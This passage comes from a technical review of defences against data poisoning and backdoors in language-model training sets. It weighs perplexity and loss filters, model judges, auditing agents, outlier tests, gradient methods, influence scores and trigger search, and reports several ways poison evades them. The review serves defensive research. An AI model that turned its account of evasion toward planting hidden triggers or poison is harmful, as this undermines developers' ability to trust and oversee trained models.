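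The first check was perplexity, which exposes poisoned text only if the text reads oddly. Here the poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter that removes high-perplexity examples would have tended to remove clean ones first. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern for poisoned test questions and similar data, with lower typical perplexity for poisoned inputs than for clean ones on all three tasks. A filter limited to a 5% false alarm rate caught 2.8% of one kind of poison and none of another.

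Three bias detectors did no better:

- A toxicity classifier rated none of the responses toxic, whether clean or poisoned.
- Regard, which measures whether a text speaks well or badly of people, rated 61.4% of the clean responses negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones.
- Honest, which looks for hurtful language, gave almost identical scores of 0.006 to the clean responses and 0.008 to the poisoned ones.

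These failures are unsurprising, since developers built such tools to detect insults and prejudice, not advertisements. The last check, a language-model judge, had a broader task. Chaudhari and colleagues asked the open model Qwen2-32B to rate each example from 1 to 10 for any kind of bias. The poisoned examples received low scores, distributed much like those of clean examples from other tasks. The team gives no detection rate. It also designed the poison to get past this kind of judge, so less careful poison might be easier to catch. But in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a judge found only 4.1% of the poison in crowdsourced maths data.

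The judge had difficulty because nobody had told it what to look for. A defender who knew about Gibble could find every poisoned example with a text search. Since defenders rarely know the poisoning objective, Chaudhari and colleagues propose detailed guidelines for each task. For instance, a review summary should not suggest alternative products, and generated code should import only approved libraries. A separate judge for each task would flag violations, and people would review the flagged examples.

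The team did not test this proposal, but it seems sensible. A rule against recommendations would make it easy to fault a recommendation for Gibble, which is otherwise hard to fault. The approach suits narrow tasks better than open conversation, where few such rules would make sense. It also would not help with the children's poems, because no reasonable guideline would forbid a poem set in Hawaii.

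A fine-tuning set can teach harmful behaviour even when every example in it is harmless on its own, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025). Better guidelines or a stronger judge therefore cannot fully overcome the limits of checking examples one at a time.

### Judges that compare examples

A judge can also work on many examples at once. In a two-stage design that Draganov and colleagues tested, a model first reads 1,000 examples and lists any suspicious themes, then goes through the whole dataset and removes the examples that match them. On a standard backdoor dataset with a made-up word as the trigger, this judge caught 100% of the poison with a false alarm rate of 6.0%. Some of those flags were arguably justified, since the team found that the flagged examples contained bad behaviour even without the trigger. On one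 of the team's own clean datasets, the false alarm rate was 7.8%.

The first stage has the same weakness as human sampling, because the model can list a theme only if it appears among the 1,000 examples. If 1% of a set is poisoned, about ten of the 1,000 will be poisoned. If only 32 examples in 33,000 are poisoned, as in one of the backdoor experiments of Bowers and colleagues, there is a 38% chance that the model will see none. Even when it had many poisoned examples to read, the judge flagged almost none of those that carried covert preferences.

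The most thorough kind of judge is an auditing agent, a model that uses software tools to investigate a whole fine-tuning job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built one for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a malicious customer might use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could open individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, test it with harmful requests, and run code. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

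The team ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of audits of malicious jobs that flagged the job, so it is not comparable with a rate for individual examples.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
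| The same, plus a summary of the dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All tools except running code | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is the 56.2% in the bottom row, but it is fragile. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false alarm rate means one mistaken audit. The rate drops to 4.2% if the agent can't run code, although the two versions of the agent are almost level at 5% false alarms. The figures in the right-hand column are probably a better guide. They suggest that an agent with all its tools raises the alarm in about six out of ten audits of malicious jobs, and that reading examples accounts for most of that rate.

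The summaries mattered most for an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. The agent opened examples one at a time, and its audits lasted about 20 steps. Even if it had spent every step reading, it would have missed all the harmful examples 82% of the time. Other models read every part of the dataset to produce the summaries, and with them the agent could detect the attack.

Repeating the audit also helped. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job and an eleventh weigh their reports. Using only training examples and questions to the models, this group detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. Running the group costs at least ten times as much as running one agent.

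Some false alarms pointed to real problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data, including Alpaca, can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the agent sometimes detected this. A provider might want to know about the weakening, but these alarms make it harder to tell an attack from a side effect.

Flagging a whole dataset does not identify which examples to delete. In several cases, however, the agent explained the attack in its report and even named the trigger, which the developer could then search for. Questioning the fine-tuned model also requires training it first, which takes little compute for a small fine-tuning set but a lot for a pretraining corpus.

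### One model call per web document

A judge that reads the examples before training does not have that problem, but on a web corpus it has to read a lot of text. The table shows the cost at two assumed prices, 10 cents per million tokens for a small model and $1 for a stronger one. These costs exclude the judge's instructions and written verdicts.

| Dataset | Tokens to read | Small model | Stronger model |
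|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fine-tuning examples of 1,000 tokens | 10 million | $1 | $10 |
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | $593,000 | $5.93 million |

Olmo 3's largest model cost $2.75 million to train, so the small judge would add about a fifth to that cost and the stronger one would more than triple it. Judging the unfiltered starting pool of 252.6 billion documents would cost roughly 40 times as much as judging the final mix. A large company could afford to have a small model read its final mix once. But at the two-stage judge's 6% false alarm rate, it would flag about 232 million clean documents, which the developer would have to discard without reading.

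A cheaper method is to run the judge on a sample and train a small classifier to imitate its verdicts. Judging 500,000 documents of average length from the Olmo 3 mix would cost less than $1,000 even at the higher price, and the classifier could then process the rest of the corpus at far lower cost than a language model. The classifier would still recognise common faults that show in the wording, such as spam or abuse, but it would probably lose most of the judge's ability to tell whether a fluent statement is false or a working program is insecure, because that depends on understanding the content.

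The classifier would also have little chance to learn about rare poison. If 250 of the 3.87 billion documents in the mix were poisoned, there would be only about a 3% chance that the sample contained one. The developer could add poisoned documents from known attacks, but the classifier would then learn to recognise those attacks rather than new ones. A classifier for a few specific dangers may be more realistic. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a narrower version of the filtering problem as more tractable because there may be only a small range of catastrophically bad behaviours to look for.

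Fluent poison can easily pass existing classifiers. Zhang and colleagues ran text from the web poisoning service through the quality classifier used to build DCLM-baseline, a published pretraining dataset. The classifier scored 42.6% of the poison above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. A classifier trained to copy a judge's verdicts on poison might do better, since this one was trained to pick out good writing.

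A developer could also have a classifier pick out the most suspicious 1% of documents and a judge read only those. This would cut the cost of judging Olmo 3's mix to between about $6,000 and $60,000. But the judge can't catch anything the classifier misses. If the classifier caught 80% of the poison and the judge recognised 90% of what it received, the combined detection rate would be 72%. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents, 700 would remain in the corpus, nearly three times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish.

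## Outlier tests: examples that differ from the rest

An outlier test converts every example into numbers and flags those that lie far from the rest of the dataset. It does not require a definition of a fault, whereas reviewers and language-model judges have to recognise one in the text.

Outlier tests rely on the assumption that poisoned examples are few and resemble each other more than they resemble clean data. This is reasonable for a simple backdoor, because every poisoned example contains the same trigger and teaches the same response. Many of the tests measure this resemblance in the model's representations, the long lists of numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the usual argument that, as a model learns to connect the trigger with the attacker's chosen output, its representations of poisoned examples line up more closely with each other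 than with those of clean examples with the same output.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a test on this idea for image classifiers. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data, then takes one class at a time, such as all the images labelled "bird":

1. Take the representation of each image from one of the model's later layers.
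2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average from each.
3. Find the top singular vector, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Measure how far each image lies along that direction (its projection) and square the result to get its score.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and retrain on the rest.

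Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, five of them poisoned, and each representation has only ten numbers. Among the clean examples, the variance is 1 in nine directions and 2 in the tenth, which reflects the length of the answer. All five poisoned examples lie about 8 units from the clean average in the same direction, one of the first nine. They add 0.05 × 0.95 × 8², or 3.04, to the variance in that direction, bringing it to about 4. This exceeds the variance of 2 for answer length, so the top singular vector points towards the poison. The poison also shifts the overall average 0.4 units in that direction, so a typical poisoned example scores (8 − 0.4)², or about 58. A clean example 3 units out on the opposite side scores (−3 − 0.4)², or about 12. Removing the seven highest-scoring examples removes all five poisoned ones and two clean ones.

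Now suppose the five poisoned examples lie just as far out, but each in a different direction. Each adds only 0.01 × 0.99 × 8², or 0.63, to the variance in its own direction. Answer length now has the largest variance, at 2, and the poisoned examples have answers of ordinary length. The test therefore removes the seven examples with the most unusual lengths and probably leaves all five poisoned examples in place.

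With only ten numbers, a simpler test of distance from the average would still catch these five, but real representations often have thousands. If a representation has 4,096 numbers that vary independently with a variance of 1, the squared distance of a clean example from the average is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90, so the extra 64 from the poison is too small to stand out. Tran and colleagues found a similar problem in real images, where the overall sizes of clean and poisoned representations overlapped heavily.

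Their own test worked well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to one class. In their main experiments, the mark then fooled the model on 74% to 99.9% of test images. After one round of removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of that for a model trained on clean data. Most runs left ten or fewer poisoned images in the data, and the worst left 57 of 250.

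The calculation above also shows why rare poison is harder to find. A group that makes up a share *p* of the data, at a distance *D* from the rest, adds *p*(1 − *p*)*D*² to the variance, so a rarer group has to be farther away to add the same amount. Tran and colleagues prove that the test can separate the two groups if *D*² is at least 6σ²/*p*, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. With σ² equal to 1, that means a distance of 11 units when 5% of the data is poisoned and 77 units when 0.1% is. The condition is stricter than necessary, since 8 units were enough in the small example, but the distance needed still grows as the poison gets rarer.

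Step 5 also requires a guess at the amount of poison, which a real developer doesn't know. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guess with a fixed share of the data to remove, then compared 28 versions of the test on models that work with program code. The comparison covered three kinds of trigger at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In two-thirds of these scenarios, the settings earlier researchers had used were not the best. In one case with 5% poison, the attack success rate stayed at 100% after filtering with the usual settings but fell to 4.29% with better ones.

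The comparison took 1,260 GPU hours, and no version was best against every attack. The detection rate was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived, so Le and colleagues propose another measure for choosing the settings. The detection rate may be a poor predictor because a small remainder of the poison is enough to teach the behaviour.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) also starts from a model trained on the suspect data. For each class, the method takes the representations from the last hidden layer, compresses them to fewer numbers, and divides them into two groups with k-means. This should separate clean examples from poisoned ones, because the model gives them the same label for different reasons. Among images labeled "bird", for example, the clean ones have the features of a bird, while the poisoned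 ones have the trigger and the features of whatever they really show.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that K-means produces two groups whether or not the data contains poison. The developer therefore needs some other sign that one group is poisoned, such as a high silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that this score did not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that also contained backdoored ones, and many clean sets scored higher. The backdoors in that test were weaknesses in normally trained models, so planted ones may be easier to separate.

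Both of these tests sort the data by class, but most responses from a language model don't fall into classes. CUBE, a version for text, clusters the representations of the whole dataset instead. In 12 experiments on question-answering data, it caught all of the poisoned examples, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 10% to 65% of the clean ones.

### Perplexity and loss filters

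Perplexity filters look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. One of them, ONION, deletes each word in turn and measures whether the rest becomes more predictable. If it does, the word may be a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ONION on two collections of Chinese-English translations. ONION caught every example whose trigger was a rare word, but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples in one collection and 85.4% in the other. Clean text contains many names and technical terms that a model finds hard to predict. Some poison is also more predictable than clean data, such as the advertisements for Gibble in the experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues.

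Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and in fine-tuning it measures how badly the model predicts the target response. A loss filter discards the examples with the highest loss after the model has trained for a while, on the theory that the model learns ordinary tasks sooner than it learns the poison.

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested whether high loss identifies poisoned examples. They used a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 1% of which they had poisoned to make a model refuse harmless questions about chosen topics or groups of people. After six passes through the data, discarding the 5,000 examples with the highest loss would have removed 48% of the poison, compared with about 50% for discarding half the data at random. They attribute this to safety training, which had already taught the model to refuse and so made the poisoned responses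 easy to predict.

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the opposite theory, that a model learns a backdoor faster than its ordinary task because a backdoor links many prompts to one response. If so, the poison would have unusually low loss. Each theory may be right for different kinds of poison, and a developer who doesn't know the poisoning objective can't tell whether to discard the examples with the highest loss or the lowest.

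### Word-frequency ratios

A trigger word should be much more common in examples with the attacker's chosen output than in the rest. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, measure this with a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR(*w*, *t*) = log[P(*w* | output *t*) / P(*w* | other outputs)].

Here P(*w* | output *t*) is the fraction of all words in examples with output *t* that are the word *w*. If a word makes up 0.3% of the words in positive film reviews and 0.02% of those in negative ones, the ratio is 15 and its natural logarithm is 2.7.

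The researchers poisoned 5% of the positive reviews in a fine-tuning set for a small model with 80 million parameters. The trigger, "seriously", scored highest of any word, at 2.71. The next word was close, at 2.34, because some harmless words are also much more common in praise than in criticism. The second stage of the test therefore inserts each of the top candidates into negative reviews and checks whether the trained model classifies them as positive. The true trigger changed far more answers than any other candidate.

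The trigger also stood out when only 1% or 3% of the positive reviews contained it, although the backdoor needed 4% to 5% to work well. These poisoned reviews had correct labels. With mislabelled reviews, 20 examples, or 0.2% of the data, were enough for a 100% attack success rate. The test needed a looser threshold to find these triggers, which meant checking more candidates.

The method suits tasks with a few fixed answers. A chatbot's responses are nearly all different, so it is unclear what should count as "output *t*". The method also fails to detect poison that has no trigger word.

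### Tests for models that write free text

Newer tests deal with free text by comparing either the responses or the examples' gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on that example alone would change the model's parameters.

Wu and colleagues' method, GraCeFul, computes the gradient of the model's final layer for each example. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail. GraCeFul keeps the 1/64 of the result that captures the broadest patterns and compresses it to 32 numbers per example. It then divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It does not need a model trained on the suspect data.

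Chen and colleagues first have a small reference model, which the attacker must not have poisoned, answer every prompt in the dataset. They mark an example as suspicious if any sentence of its response shares little wording with the reference answer. They then cluster the suspicious responses by their word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many responses. They treat the most loosely packed cluster as clean and the tighter ones as poison.

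The most recent of the three, *GradSentry*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), scores each gradient separately. The gradient of the final layer is a large grid of numbers, which can be broken down into a series of simpler patterns. The singular values give the strength of each pattern. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and computes the spectral entropy:

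*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16.

*H* is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces patterns the model already has, while a poisoned one has to both preserve the normal answer and attach the planted response to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more patterns. GradSentry plots the scores of the whole dataset and sets its threshold in the gap between the low and high groups. If it can't find a gap, it uses 0.7.

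This loosens the assumption behind outlier tests. Poisoned examples no longer have to resemble each other, as long as each scores higher than clean data.

The table gives each team's main results for its own method. The false alarm rates for GraCeFul and GradSentry follow from their published scores.

| Method | Data | Triggers | Poison rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
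| GraCeFul | Four question-answering sets | Rare tokens; a fixed sentence; words in several parts of the prompt | 10% | 87–100% | About 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Two translation sets | Rare words; pairs of interjections; a sentence structure | 1%, 2% and 5% | 96–99.8% | 0.0% |
| GradSentry | The same four question-answering sets | The three used for GraCeFul, and a biblical writing style | 10% | 100% | Under 0.1% to about 10% |

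All three methods cut the attack success rate to zero in these tests. With GraCeFul, about 43 of 340 poisoned examples remained in the worst case, too few for that backdoor to work. GradSentry also caught all of the poison at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. It did the same against an attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade it.

Independent tests of GraCeFul were less encouraging. When Chen and colleagues ran it on 10,000 examples from one of their translation sets, it caught 49.3% of the poisoned examples when 1% of the data was poisoned and 34.0% when 2% was. On their other translation set, it caught 83.8% at the 1% rate, but the 16 or so poisoned examples it missed were enough for an attack success rate of 61.6%. GraCeFul also removes data when there is no poison, because it always discards its smaller cluster. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on a clean question-answering set,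 it discarded almost half of the examples.

Chen and colleagues' method depends on repeated wording in the poisoned responses, so these successes may not extend to other poison. In the question-answering experiments, every poisoned response ended with the same sentence and a link. In the translation experiments, the poisoned responses contained fixed phrases, such as a rude sentence after the translation. The method might catch the advertisements for Gibble, which all contain an unusual name, but it would probably miss the children's poems set in the United States, which need not share any wording.

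The reference model is also less useful for open conversation than for translation, because good answers to a request for advice may share very few words, while good translations of a sentence share many. Clean datasets contain tight clusters too, such as refusals of harmful requests, which often begin the same way.

GradSentry may work partly by detecting long responses, which is a simpler explanation of its results than the one its developers give. The gradient of the final layer is a sum with one term for each token the model is learning to predict, so it can't have more non-zero singular values than there are tokens. If the model learns only from the response, a response of fewer than seven tokens can never score above 0.7. Answers to factual questions are often that short, and the planted sentence makes them much longer. If GradSentry does depend on length, it would raise many false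 alarms in a fine-tuning set where clean answers run to several paragraphs.

### Poison that resembles ordinary data

The poison in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* was meant to make a model reveal questions that other people had contributed to its training data. The poisoned responses had no repeated sentence that a filter could find. Furukawa and Oprea tried a language-model judge and three anomaly detectors, and ran each detector on the prompts alone, on the responses alone and on both together.

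The best of the nine gave the F1 score of 0.378 mentioned earlier, where

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Its precision was 36.9% and its detection rate 38.8%, whereas flagging 2% of the data at random would give about 2% for both. Five of the nine tests caught no poison.

Furukawa and Oprea also set the detectors' threshold at 2% to match the known share of poison, which a real developer would not know. The best detector got its result from the responses alone. It found nothing when run on the prompts alone, and its F1 score fell to 0.139 when run on both together. A developer who did not already know which examples were poisoned could not tell which of the nine results to trust.

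### Poison rates in benchmarks

Most tests in this field use poison rates of 1% to 10%, and some use much higher rates. An attacker may need far less, since backdoors worked at rates below 0.1% in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Bowers and colleagues.

Whether a benchmark's poisoning rate is realistic depends on the size of the dataset. A rate of 1% is a fair test for a set of 5,000 examples, where it means 50 poisoned examples, but not for something like Olmo 3's fine-tuning set of about 2.3 million, where 100 poisoned examples would be 0.004%. The rates in image experiments can also mislead. Tran and colleagues' 5% refers to a single class, and those 250 images are only about 0.5% of the whole dataset.

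High poison rates make outlier tests look better because a larger group of poisoned examples is easier to find and each false alarm lowers precision less. Some of this effect is visible at the low end of the published range. At poison rates of 5% or less, GradSentry's average F1 was 0.82, which corresponds to a precision of about 70% with all the poison caught.

On completely clean data, GradSentry flagged between 0.06% and 10.6% of the examples, depending on the dataset, with an average of 2.8%. At the lowest rate, it would flag about 1,400 clean examples in a set of 2.3 million. Even if it also caught all 100 poisoned examples, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. At the average rate, it would flag about 65,000 clean examples, which is too many for a developer to read, though discarding them all would be acceptable.

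### Outliers in a web corpus

Tran and colleagues stress that their test works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones much more than clean ones differ from each other. Clean examples can vary somewhat, since the test still removed nearly all the poison when the researchers merged the "cat" and "dog" classes into a single class of pets. A web corpus is a much harder case because it contains recipes, source code, court judgments and pages in hundreds of languages. The directions of greatest variation would probably reflect language and format rather than poisoning.

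The web also contains many small groups of documents that resemble each other and little else. One shop may have thousands of product pages built from the same template, and a few dozen scientific papers may share the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". An outlier test cannot distinguish these groups from poison, because they fit its assumption equally well.

Real poison would be far less noticeable than many clean outliers. In the example with 100 representations, the five poisoned ones lay 8 units from the clean average. To have the same effect on the variance, 250 poisoned documents among 260 million would have to lie about 1,800 units away.

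A developer could sort the corpus into smaller groups by language, topic or website and test each one separately. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one group of 25,000, they would make up 1% of it, which is within the range that researchers have tested. But 260 million documents would make more than 10,000 such groups, each with its own unusual pages. Removing the highest-scoring 1.5% of each group, as the spectral test would for an expected poison rate of 1%, would discard about 3.9 million documents. That loss is acceptable, but the approach fails if the attacker spreads the poisoned documents across many topics and sites.

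Getting the representations or gradients for an outlier test can take much less computation than pretraining. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Computing representations for Olmo 3's whole pretraining mix with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 7% of the computation needed to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on it, or roughly $170,000 at Olmo 3's costs. Full gradients would take about 22%, or $500,000. GradSentry stores only one number per document, and its computation would fall between these two figures if it computed only the final layer's gradient.

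Other methods would take much more compute. Spectral signatures and activation clustering require a model that has already learned the backdoor, so the developer would have to pretrain once before the test and again after removing the poison. A small stand-in model might work for simple backdoors, since Souly and colleagues' smallest models learned the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents too. GraCeFul's clustering can require comparing every pair of examples, which means 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 examples and about 7.5 billion billion for the documents in Olmo 3's mix. Chen and colleagues ran out of memory on their full translation sets, so they tested GraCeFul on samples of 10,000.

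GradSentry needs the least compute of the gradient methods on a web corpus, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning data and say that its use in pretraining needs further study. There would be so few poisoned documents among billions that the scores would show no visible gap, so the method would have to use its default threshold of 0.7. Documents in Olmo 3's mix average about 1,500 tokens, so the limit that keeps short answers below that threshold would not apply, and the test might flag a large part of the corpus.

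## Working back from a trained model: influence scores and trigger search

A developer can also train a model on the suspect data, look for bad behaviour and then work out which examples caused it. Influence scores start from one known response and estimate how much each training example contributed to it. Trigger search looks for the input that switches a backdoor on, so the developer can find the examples that contain it. Both methods rely on how examples affected the model, so in principle they can catch poison that looks normal.

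### The influence score

Suppose a fine-tuned model keeps recommending an unknown company when it summarises product reviews. The developer could retrain the model without each training example in turn and check whether the recommendation becomes less likely. With 10,000 examples, that would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, estimate the effect of removing each example from a single trained model.

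Let *L*(*z*) be the loss on an example *z*, which is low when the model predicts the response well. Training searches for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss *J* over all *N* examples, and at that point the gradient of *J* is zero. If one training example *z* then gets a small extra weight ε, the lowest point moves by Δθ, to a place where

∇*J* + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0.

For a small move, ∇*J* changes from zero to about *H*Δθ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *J*, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the move gives

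Δθ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

This changes the loss on a test case *t* by about ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀΔθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The influence score *I*(*z*, *t*) is the negative of the gradient on the test case, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient on the training example. Removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*N*, so it changes the loss on *t* by about −*I*(*z*, *t*)/*N*.

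The meaning of the sign depends on the test case, a prompt paired with a response. If the response is the unwanted one, a negative score means training on *z* made it more likely, so the most negative examples are the suspects. If the response is the correct one, the suspects have positive scores. Some papers and software leave out the minus sign, which reverses both readings.

A two-parameter model shows what the Hessian does. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) on the test case and (3, 2) on the training example, and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the gradients directly gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, mostly from the first parameter. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 6/4 + 2/0.5 = 5.5, mostly from the second. The loss is flatter along the second parameter, so a single example can move that parameter further before the other examples counteract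 it. The influence score is the negative of this sum, −5.5, and removing the example from a set of 1,000 would raise the test loss by about 0.0055.

Influence scores for real models are estimates, partly because the models are far too large for an exact calculation. With a billion parameters, *H* has a billion billion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10²⁷ operations, nearly 900 times the computation needed to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. *H* may also have no inverse, so researchers add a small constant, called a damping term, along its diagonal. The derivation also assumes that training ended at a well-defined lowest point, which is rarely true of neural networks.

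The usual approximation for language models is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of *H* with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion numbers to 34 million. A correction then rescales the result to fit the gradients better. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) reports that such approximations have made influence scores feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

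Even approximate influence scores require a test case, so the defender needs a symptom to investigate. For a backdoor, the test prompt should contain the trigger, because the poisoned examples may have had little effect on the response to a prompt without it.

### Influence scores on poisoned fine-tuning sets

Li tried to find poisoned examples without knowing what misbehavior they cause. The method scores every training example twice, first against ordinary test inputs and then against the same inputs with words added to reverse their meaning. An ordinary film review that helps the model on the original inputs should hurt it on the reversed ones, so its score should change sign. A poisoned example should have a strong score that keeps its sign, because it ties the trigger to one answer whatever the rest of the text means.

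The main test used 50,000 examples to fine-tune T5-small, a small Google model. In 1,000 of them, the name "James Bond" appeared with a positive label, whatever the text said. The poisoning modestly raised the share of positive answers across 32 test tasks, from 62.1% after clean fine-tuning to 64.4%.

The double scoring flagged 653 examples, or 1.3% of the data, and 23 of them were poisoned. That is a precision of 3.5% and a detection rate of 2.3%. A random selection of 653 examples would have contained about 13 poisoned ones, so the method did only slightly better than chance. Li also gave the method help that a real defender would lack by choosing the 100 test inputs with the most poison keywords. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that the method requires no knowledge of the attack.

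Combining six ways of changing the test inputs worked much better on a separate set of 1,000 examples, about 33 of them poisoned. One rule flagged the examples whose scores varied most across the six versions. It flagged about 50 examples, including all the poisoned ones, for a precision of 66%. A stricter rule, which required several kinds of change to agree, caught 91% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. After Li removed the 50 examples and retrained, the share of positive answers returned to the level of a clean model. The 50 examples are 5% of the data, although Li gives the figure as about 3%.

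A third test removed closer to 1% of the data. Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school maths problems, so that a model with 1.3 billion parameters answered "James Bond always wins" when the prompt contained the name "James Bond". Six of the ten most suspicious examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. Removing those 100 and retraining cut the rate of the planted answer to zero without affecting accuracy.

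This is a surprisingly good result, since about 60 poisoned examples must have remained. Perhaps the 15 that Li removed had taught most of the backdoor, or the rest were too few to teach it. Li does not report a run with 100 randomly chosen examples removed, so it is unclear how much of the recovery is due to the scores.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, check for a list of possible faults instead of starting from a known symptom. They studied summarisation models and poison that needs no trigger. Their method fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents. It then checks only the examples with the largest scores, positive or negative, for the wrong sentiment, toxic language, factual errors or bias against a group. DataInf, an approximation that needs less compute than EK-FAC, calculates the scores for a model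 with 400 million parameters in under an hour on one GPU.

The method's precision was 85% to 92%. Thota and Nilizadeh then used gradient-ascent unlearning, which adjusts the model to make the poisoned summaries less likely, instead of retraining it. This recovered an average of 85.3% of the original behaviour and used a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for retraining. Against attackers who anticipated the defence, it recovered 78% to 82%.

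These results are much better than Li's on the large set, but the task was easier in two ways. The poison made up between 2.5% and 50% of the data, and the checks matched the faults the researchers had planted. An accurate summary that also advertised a company would pass all four checks. The method also works only if poison has a large effect on ordinary documents. That is reasonable to expect of poison without a trigger, but a backdoor may have almost no effect on these documents.

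### Searching a model for its trigger

Trigger search tries candidate inputs on the trained model and looks for a change in behaviour. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 one-token candidates, which a computer can test, but a million billion three-token candidates, which are too many to test. Search methods therefore differ mainly in how they narrow the list.

They also differ in whether recovery means finding the planted trigger itself or any string that switches the behaviour on. Any such string is enough to show that the model has a problem, and finding one is easier than finding the planted trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time in their smallest model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other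 than the planted trigger can also produce the harmful response.

To find the poisoned examples, however, the developer needs a string that appears in them. A text search of a fine-tuning set takes seconds and returns every example that contains the string. The developer can then check whether the responses in those examples share a fault, delete the bad examples and retrain.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models to test this kind of search. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The backdoors have four objectives: making the model comply with harmful requests, label unsafe prompts as safe, give strongly negative answers, or speak badly of one person. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each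 objective and model size.

| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label unsafe prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answer negatively | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Speak badly of one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Without the trigger, the last two behaviours appeared at most 3% of the time. Compliance with harmful requests was less well hidden and appeared up to 45% of the time.

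Hughes and colleagues compared four search methods. The simplest, a token look-up, inserts each of about 24,000 candidates into some 150 prompts and ranks them by attack success rate, which takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The other three use the model's gradients to alter a string step by step until it produces the unwanted behaviour. They never found a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get round a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

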